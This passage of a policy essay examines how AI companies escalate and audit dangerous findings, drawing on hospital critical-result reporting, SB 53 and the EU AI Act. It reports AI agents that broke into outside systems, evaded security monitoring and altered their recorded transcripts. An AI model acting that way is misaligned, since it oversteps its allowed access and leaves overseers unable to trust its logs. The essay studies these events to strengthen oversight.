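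- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The break-in involved a loss of control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, both of which the law mentions. But the first three definitions don't apply, because nobody was reported hurt and no public estimate of the damage came near $1 billion.

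The fourth is less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws and had not asked them to evade its own monitoring.

A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an article on the technology news site TNW. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a flaw is not deception, or that the agents were trying to finish a test and were not aiming to undermine the company. It could also dispute that the behavior showed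 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first of these answers is reasonable, but the last looks weak given how far the agents got. The usual reading, that the law did not cover the incident, is probably right, though less certain than KQED's account implies. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other authorities.

The high thresholds also leave out serious but smaller incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both the casualty and the damage thresholds. They also point out that SB 53 treats each incident separately, so a series of smaller, related incidents might never qualify.

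### Whether EU law reaches unreleased models

The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's list, which includes death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits Hugging Face much better than anything in California's law, and OpenAI has signed the Code.

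The dispute is over which models these duties cover. TNW argues that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never released carried out most of the break-in. Article 2(8) of the act supports TNW's argument by exempting research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

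There are three replies. First, a company that uses an unreleased model for its ordinary work, such as writing code for its products, is not using it solely for research. Second, the act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and these agents acted on the real internet, although OpenAI had not planned that. Third, OpenAI's first account also named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. If that model was on the European market in July, the company may have had to report the model's part in the attack, because the Code also covers indirect involvement.

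The act's explanation doesn't settle the matter. Recital 97 excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, but it also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The exemption is stronger for a model that a company only trains and tests than for one that its staff use every day. This problem does not arise with the third reply, so the Commission would do well to establish first which released models took part. TNW reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month.

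A company may report an incident even when it is unclear whether it has to. OpenAI filed an EU incident report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has explained which obligation the report came under, and none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

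### Changes proposed since the break-in

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on August 3 for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He also wants them to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. These records would let outsiders check a company's account of a hack, but they could include working attacks, so someone would have to remove the dangerous parts before publication.

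On August 21, OpenAI made a narrower request, asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

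That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the intrusions by Anthropic's models. It might not cover the German wiki if nothing confidential was at risk. It would not cover a finding like Astra's, because a finding is about what a model could do if someone used or released it.

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said that extra requirements could protect established companies from smaller rivals, but that they might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection applies more to monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, than to reporting, which would add little to the expenses of a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

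Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI published its proposal with only days left in California's legislative session, and TNW reported that it was unclear whether changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the changes did not pass.

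### Proposals for earlier warning

Well before the 2026 incidents, researchers had proposed reporting capability findings without waiting for harm to occur. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities and near misses, as well as actual harm. Governments would also receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, which would protect most commercial secrets.

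The proposal separates the audiences sensibly, but the distinction is hard to apply. A new way to train a model to behave safely is both a safeguard that others should know about and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but offer no precise rule. They also suggest sending cyber findings to cybersecurity agencies and biological findings to biosecurity agencies. This gets reports to experts sooner, but the developer must choose the right agency.

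*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central coordinator to address that problem. Developers, evaluators and others who find a dangerous capability would report it to the coordinator, which would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare a defense. The coordinator resembles a hospital call center, and here too the evaluator should join the call to answer technical questions.

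Neither proposal shows which reports should go beyond one country. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for that decision and tested them on ten real incidents and variations. The criteria led to international escalation in five cases, a lower-level alert in two and no international response in three.

Some events would trigger escalation without any proof of harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. The model for this rule is the World Health Organization's, under which a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues justify such triggers when three conditions hold:

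1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. No single organization can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

Under these criteria, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have gone straight to international escalation as a loss of control. The Astra finding would not have, because the criteria apply to events observed in use and leave findings from internal tests to the developer.

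The test also gives some reason for caution, because the criteria discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which a credible warning had failed to reach the right people. The researchers chose the incidents on which they tested their own design, and ten cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

### Warnings between companies

Member companies can share findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

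In July, a private warning would have reached Anthropic only slightly sooner than OpenAI's public one. Companies would help each other more by sharing early signs they aren't ready to publish. If OpenAI had told other members in May what its staff had seen, Anthropic might have checked its own evaluations almost two months earlier. But OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about it, so a company has to fix its internal escalation before it can warn anyone else.

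Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This rewards participation but is a poor rule for urgent warnings, because a company that refuses to share may also be careless about safety, and the people its models could harm had no part in that decision. Developers could reserve detailed research for contributors and send urgent warnings to everyone.

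The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The promise doesn't yet specify what an evaluator with an urgent finding should do, but it could become useful if the signers agree on what counts as serious and whom to call.

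### Evaluators who could go to a government

All these routes depend on the developer to make the report. An outside evaluator working inside the company could provide a second one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and set out how they might escalate a serious concern:

1. They tell a senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the company's response.
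2. If the concern is serious or remains unresolved, they tell the board or another oversight body.
3. In exceptional cases, they send a government body a largely unredacted report.

The evaluator and the company would agree in advance what justifies the third step, which agency receives the report, and what the report must leave out. Possible grounds include a likely legal violation and an imminent threat to safety.

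Charnock and colleagues recommend the first two steps now and the third as the practice matures. They expect companies to resist the third while assessments are voluntary, because reporting to a government can lead to legal trouble. That prediction is fair, but this order would introduce the strongest safeguard last. One compromise is to start with a single narrow trigger for reporting, such as a model acting without authorization in another organization's systems, because a company would struggle to justify not reporting that.

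Early experience shows that these arrangements are promising but depend on goodwill. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR found one flaw that had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

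The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has also promised them ongoing access. As Charnock and colleagues describe these commitments, neither company's includes a right for evaluators to report to a government. The evaluators might still have whistleblower protection, depending on where they work.

The EU Code gives some outside evaluators a way to publish their findings. Companies that sign it may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules when testing models already on the market. A company's disclosure procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is a reasonable time to repair a flaw, but too long to delay a warning about an attack in progress.

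### Secrecy and the cryptography findings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder question about disclosure because some of their models' discoveries could themselves be dangerous. A published weakness in the cryptography that protects bank transfers, messages and software updates could help attackers everywhere, and replacing a widely used system takes years.

Anthropic published one set of results on November 30. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. It had also found results that support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards based on these methods, but expected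 the attack to improve. Publication let outside experts check the work within days and posed little immediate risk to users.

The companies handled other findings differently, telling the US government about weaknesses their models had found without publishing the details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from the lattice results.

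The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

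Secrecy gives defenders time, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose another group has a 5 percent chance of finding a weakness each month. The chance that it stays undiscovered for a year is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, and for two years about 29 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the monthly chance would probably rise as AI models improve. Keeping a weakness secret is therefore worthwhile only if people use the time to replace the weak system.

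The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Secrecy also prevents most experts from checking the findings or working on repairs. An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness may be tempted to use it instead of helping to fix it, so the agency should not be the only one told.

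On balance, the companies were right to withhold working details of attacks on systems that people still use. The case for a pause in research is weaker, since a pause would slow defenders without stopping rivals. The officials offered a useful compromise by advising organizations to switch sooner, which gave them something to do without showing attackers how to break anything. The companies and governments should set a date for reviewing the secrecy so that it doesn't continue by default.

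### Sending results directly to patients

Some health laws also require notices that prompt people to act without giving them every detail. Pennsylvania's Act 112 of 2018 requires imaging providers to notify patients directly when a scan shows a significant abnormality, meaning one that would lead a reasonable person to seek further care within three months. The provider must send the notice within 20 days of sending the results to the doctor who ordered the scan.

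The notice, which need not contain a diagnosis, gives the date of the test and the doctor's name, states that the results need further discussion, and recommends contacting the doctor as soon as possible. The patient can then prompt a doctor who has missed the result, as some patients did in the Houston study.

Twenty days is far too slow for a critical result, so Act 112 only backs up the urgent call to a doctor. The law also exempts plain X-rays, so it would not have helped someone like the English patient whose chest X-ray showed possible cancer.

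Notifying patients directly can worry them before a doctor has explained the result. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal*, surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers at four American medical centers. About 17 percent of those with abnormal results said that seeing them before hearing from a clinician had worried them more, compared with 5 percent of those with normal results. Even so, 96 percent of all respondents wanted results immediately. Fewer than one in five of the people invited replied, and the respondents already used the online portal, so other patients may feel differently.

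An AI law could give a similar right to any organization whose systems a model has entered without permission. By analogy with Act 112, the first notice could be short, stating when the intrusion happened, which machines and accounts the model reached, what to do at once and whom to call. The developer could leave out how the model got in until the organization had repaired the weakness. The notice should be due within hours, because stolen passwords work until someone cancels them.

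A dangerous capability finding rarely involves an identifiable victim. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't write to everyone at risk, and most people couldn't act on a general warning. A health or security agency has to receive the report on their behalf.

Even when there is a victim, the developer may not know how to reach them. A hospital has its patients' addresses, but Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three affected organizations when it published its findings. A national cybersecurity agency could keep emergency contacts for companies and pass on a developer's warning at any hour.

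## Checking whether the protocol is followed

Staff may not follow a written protocol when a dangerous result arrives, so hospitals measure their own reporting and inspectors visit to check the measurements. AI companies have far fewer cases to measure, and outsiders rarely see their records.

### What hospital inspectors look for

The Joint Commission's inspectors, called surveyors, read patients' records to see whether staff followed the hospital's own rules. Spath (2008), in *Don't fail to communicate critical test results*, lists what else they ask for:

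- the hospital's list of critical tests and results
- the target time for reporting each one
- the method for measuring how often staff meet the targets
- at least 12 months of timeliness data, with signs that the hospital has used them to improve

For a scan, the hospital should record when staff completed it, when a radiologist read it and when someone told the doctor. Without all three times, nobody can tell which step was slow.

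In the first half of 2009, 38 percent of hospitals and 21 percent of outpatient organizations did not comply with the goal on critical results, according to *Joint Commission, AAAHC report most common problems with compliance* (2010). The goal was four years old by then, and hospitals knew that surveyors would ask about it. The figures don't separate hospitals that called doctors late from those that called on time but kept poor records.

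It is hard to tell whether compliance has improved. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2009) gives a compliance rate of 36 percent for surveys from 2003 to late 2007, the lowest for any of the safety goals. But it describes that goal as also covering spoken orders and abbreviations, so the rate may not be comparable with the one for 2009. In 2010 the Joint Commission changed the requirement again, to focus on critical results instead of critical tests. In 2019 it admitted that implementation had been inconsistent, which suggests that the problem persisted but doesn't show how common failures were.

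### What Pennsylvania's hospitals reported

Pennsylvania's hospitals also report safety problems to a state agency. From June 2004 through February 2009, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority received nearly 1,000 reports about critical tests and values. About 3 percent described serious events, including five deaths. In a third of the reports about critical laboratory values, laboratory staff had told the responsible clinician late or, in most of those cases, not at all.

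In one case, the laboratory did not call the ward about a patient's critical blood ammonia level. The result was on the computer by the afternoon, but no nurse noticed it until the night shift, and the patient's heart stopped. Staff began resuscitation and moved the patient to intensive care.

In another case, the laboratory did call the ward about a potassium level of 6.8, but nobody told the team about to perform a heart procedure, and the patient's heart stopped on the table.

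Nearly 1,000 reports in 57 months is about 17 a month for all of Pennsylvania, while Son Espases, the hospital in Palma, has about 15 critical results a day. Pennsylvania's hospitals must have handled a great many critical results in that time, so either failures were extremely rare or staff reported only a small share of them. The second explanation is much more likely, given what inspectors were finding in the same years. The reports are good evidence of how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

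### Why an audit must start from the results

A call log records only the calls that staff made. It would show the potassium result as a success but omit the ammonia result, because nobody called about it.

Suppose a laboratory's computer holds 200 critical results for one month. Its call log has entries for 180 of them, and 171 of those calls were on time. An auditor who uses the log will calculate that staff met the target for 171 of 180 results, or 95 percent. An auditor who starts from the computer will divide 171 by 200 and get 85.5 percent, and can also look up the 20 patients whose results have no log entry.

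Some Chinese laboratories may never have compared their results with their calls, which may explain part of the excellent performance they reported to Fei and colleagues. About 31 percent of the laboratories with reporting records kept them only on paper, which makes the comparison slow.

The records also often lacked one of the two times an auditor needs to calculate the delay. Although 90 percent included the time when staff reported a result, only 54 percent included the time when it was verified and ready to report. The laboratory's computer could often supply the missing time, but someone had to look it up.

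Five measures cover most of what a hospital or an AI company needs to know. The AI column is an inference from hospital practice.

| Measure | In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| On-time share | Critical results reported within the time window, divided by all critical results in the laboratory's data | Serious findings that reached the responsible recipient in time, divided by all serious findings in the evaluation data |
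| Longest delays | The slowest reports, with the cause of each | The time for every finding, since there are so few |
| Documented read-backs | Calls with a recorded read-back, divided by all calls | Calls in which the recipient restated the finding and the decision required |
| Failed contacts | Results for which staff reached nobody | Findings for which neither the recipient nor the backup answered |
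| Time to action | From the result to the start of treatment | From the finding to a pause, or to a recorded reason for not pausing |

A high read-back rate at the laboratory does not show whether staff read results back in later conversations. In one Pennsylvania case, a nurse told an emergency doctor about a potassium level of 8.5. The doctor understood 5.8 and gave no treatment until a second test also showed 8.5. This error could have happened even if the laboratory's call to the nurse was perfect. An AI company should check read-back at each handoff, including the one between the executive who orders a pause and the engineer who carries it out.

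### Tracing findings through an AI company

In an AI company, the equivalent of the laboratory's raw data is the full set of evaluation scores and transcripts. An auditor could work as follows:

1. List every evaluation run from the computing records. A run that left no transcript still used computing power.
2. Select all runs that scored above the early-warning level, a random sample of the rest, and a random sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed.
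3. Ask someone outside the evaluation team to judge how serious each one is, without seeing the original verdict.
4. For each serious finding, look for a record of who heard about it, when they heard, what they decided and whether staff carried out the decision.
5. Count a missing record as a failure until someone can show otherwise.

The first step matters because a folder of transcripts can be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the set of transcripts containing its fourth incident.

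AI records can also be wrong in ways that laboratory records seldom are. According to Charnock and colleagues, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because test environments had reset or ended early. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. Auditors should therefore compare some transcripts with network and server logs, which agents have less chance to alter.

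The third step can reveal whether reviewers are dismissing real warnings. If 3 percent of dismissals are wrong, the second reader will find at least one wrong dismissal in a random sample of 100 about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. With a sample of 20, the chance drops to about 46 percent. These figures hold only if the second reader recognizes every mistake in the sample.

A large developer can afford this kind of audit. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. Even if the transcripts accounted for the entire cost, that would be about $300 per transcript, or $60,000 for an audit of 200 transcripts.

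Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which software summarizes flagged activity and people review it. The company has also sometimes changed the filters between those stages without checking whether the changes would make them discard more real cases. If a filter discards a real case, the people who should act on it may not hear about it, as when a laboratory fails to call a clinician about a critical result.

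### Practicing with unannounced drills

A company that has had only two or three findings can't learn much from auditing them, but drills provide more cases. In a realistic drill, a small group plants an invented result in the evaluation system and records how long each step takes. Because the drill starts with the result rather than a telephone call, it also tests whether anyone decides to make the call.

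Even a perfect record in drills leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose staff pass 30 drills in a row. If their true failure rate is *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of 30 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The failure rate could therefore be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation, in this case 3/30, or 10 percent.

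| Drills in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Son Espases hospital has 30 real critical results every two days. A company that holds one drill a month needs two and a half years to reach 30, and by then its staff, models and software will have changed. If one of the 30 drills fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 15 percent.

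If only four of the 30 drills take place on a weekend and all four go well, weekend reports could still fail more than half the time (first row of the table). That would be a serious gap, because OpenAI's three security alerts all came on weekends.

A company can test single steps more often than it runs full drills. A weekly test page takes almost no effort, and a year without a missed page would suggest that the failure rate is below 6 percent. But the page tests only one step, and small failure rates add up across steps, as they do with handoffs in a hospital. Weekly pages and a full drill every month or two would be a reasonable combination.

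Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none. One unanswered call can reveal that a telephone number is out of date, and someone can correct it the same day.

Staff who get used to drills may assume that a real alert is another drill. Charnock and colleagues point out that live tests can trigger false alerts or disrupt work, and suggest that developers could tag test activity so that staff can filter it out. In a drill, only the organizers should be able to see the tag, because it would show staff that the alert isn't real. Everyone else should treat the alert as real until an organizer ends the drill with an agreed code. The drill could include pausing a harmless run that the organizers started for it.

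Outside evaluators could run some of the drills, so that managers can't choose convenient times. Inspectors make unannounced visits to nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurants. Charnock and colleagues warn that surprise visits to AI companies would be harder to arrange, since visitors need vetting and secure equipment. Evaluators who already work inside the company avoid most of that difficulty.

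### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed Anthropic several times, with greatly differing access to information. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

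The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication but did not use it, and made no redactions.

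The reviewers could judge Anthropic's conclusions, but they could not trace a warning from the employee who first saw it to the executive who decided what to do. A risk report, like a hospital's annual summary, is a finished document, and it might omit a finding that someone failed to escalate.

A second team, from METR, had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), the team also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. This matters for checking escalation because people inside a company can follow every reporting rule and still report nothing if they judge that no threshold is near.

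METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the evidence for METR's related findings. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That aim would rarely justify hiding escalation records, since a table of times, job titles and decisions would not help a rival train a model.

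### Evaluators with desks in the building

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff members moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

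Embedded evaluators are in the best position so far to check escalation. Charnock and colleagues propose that they examine the queues of flagged activity, the filters that discard some flags, and the logs of how staff handled past incidents. By attending meetings, evaluators could also see whether people make decisions as the written policy describes.

Earlier visits focused on other questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It included the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, which examined what the monitors covered and how easily an agent could fool them. Charnock and colleagues note that the published account of that test does not mention assessing escalation. METR could assess it by picking ten serious flags at random and tracing each one to a decision.

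In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

The complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic is fair, but METR has contradicted the company in public. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator is there by invitation and the company can ask it to leave. A fixed-term contract would help, as would a rule that the company must publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

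Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing may be premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

That is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to auditing escalation. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI risk to check whether the responsible executive heard about a finding within an hour. The difficult scientific question is which findings count as serious, and an auditor can partly handle it by listing disputed cases separately.

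### Scores for written frameworks

Researchers can also compare companies' published promises. SaferAI's review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Companies could have improved substantially with existing practices, since one that adopted the best of them on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

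Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Internal audit is the most relevant function here because internal auditors can read escalation records that no outsider will see.

As with the scores for risk executives, a zero may only mean that a company has not published its arrangements. A company could also score highly for an escalation rule that it does not follow.

### Penalties and powers to inspect

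Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission has broader powers. TNW reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand the information it needs to judge compliance and fine providers that withhold that information.

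Illinois has taken the approach closest to hospital accreditation. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues. How much the auditor learns about escalation will depend on how precisely each company has described its escalation process.

| Outside check | Access to internal escalation records |
|---|---|
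| METR's October review | None beyond what Anthropic put in its internal report |
| METR's November reviews | Extensive internal data, but for questions about AI research |
| METR's embedded team | Likely, because its access resembles an employee's |
| Scores for frameworks | None |
| California and New York | No routine inspection, though an investigation could seek them |
| Illinois' annual audit | Depends on what the company's framework promises |
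| European Commission | Available on request, for models that the law covers |

None of these checks has yet produced a public comparison of an AI company's escalation records with its rules. The investigations the Commission was reportedly planning in December could produce the first one if officials ask for the records from May to July.

If companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, their lawyers may advise them to keep the frameworks vague, because a company that promises to report findings within one hour is easier to fine than one that promises nothing specific. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every framework to name a responsible recipient, a backup and a time limit, while letting each company choose the details.

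### Records completed after the fact

Someone preparing for an inspection can fill in missing times and read-backs from memory, or invent them. The finished log may look better than one kept honestly, because real logs have gaps and show delays.

Computers make it easier to detect entries written after the event, because the system can save the time of each entry separately from the time the writer gives for the event. If a technician enters "called at 2:10" at 4:45, both times stay in the record. The auditor can also compare a sample of entries with telephone and paging records, and ask the recipients what they remember.

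The system should accept late entries and mark them as late, because a person dealing with an emergency should act first and write later. A late entry isn't proof of dishonesty, but if most of one team's entries are late and all of them show perfect times, the auditor has a reason to look further.

### Definitions that leave out the difficult cases

A company can also improve its on-time reporting rate by counting fewer kinds of results. Suppose that in one year it has two confirmed threshold crossings and reports both on time. It also has ten results that evaluators could not rule out as crossings, and reports only four of those on time. Its rate is 100 percent if it counts only the confirmed crossings, but 50 percent if it counts all 12 results.

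Hospitals have the same opportunity, because they write their own lists. Spath sensibly advises them to start with as few as five or six critical tests or results, so that doctors and laboratory staff can agree on the targets. But a hospital that never lengthens its list may pass every inspection while missing dangerous results it chose not to include.

The best approach is to set the definition before the year begins and count uncertain findings from the start. A company that changes the definition should calculate the rate both ways for at least one year, so that readers can tell a real improvement from a change in counting. Publishing the number of dismissed flags would also help. If that number doubles while the number of serious findings stays the same, someone should read a sample of the dismissals.

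The drawback of a broad definition is that it includes results that turn out to be harmless. An auditor can report confirmed and uncertain findings separately, and allow a longer time window for the uncertain ones when the model is secured.

### Staff who are afraid to report

The people who know that a finding was reported late are often the ones who could get into trouble for it. If managers punish them, they will report fewer delays, whether or not anything has improved. A team that reports only two delays a year may be careful, or it may be afraid to report more.

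Planted findings can help show whether a small number of reports means that there were few real findings or that many went unreported. Suppose organizers plant ten invented findings over two years, and staff report eight of them along with four real ones. If staff notice and report real findings at the same rate as planted ones, there were probably about five real findings in total. If they had reported only two of the ten planted findings, the same four real reports would suggest about 20. These are rough estimates, because ten is a small number and planted findings may be easier to notice than real ones.

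The presence of evaluators can make fear worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations out of evaluators' sight. Companies also worry that an honest internal review could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

A company can reduce the fear by promising not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly. Because this could let careless people escape responsibility, the promise should exclude deliberate concealment, false records and repeated refusal to follow the rules. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June could then explain their reasoning without risking their jobs, but the promise would not protect a manager who deleted the alert.

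A company that begins to count missed findings properly will almost certainly find more of them at first, and managers also need to respond sensibly to that increase. If the board blames the audit team for it, others will learn to stop looking.
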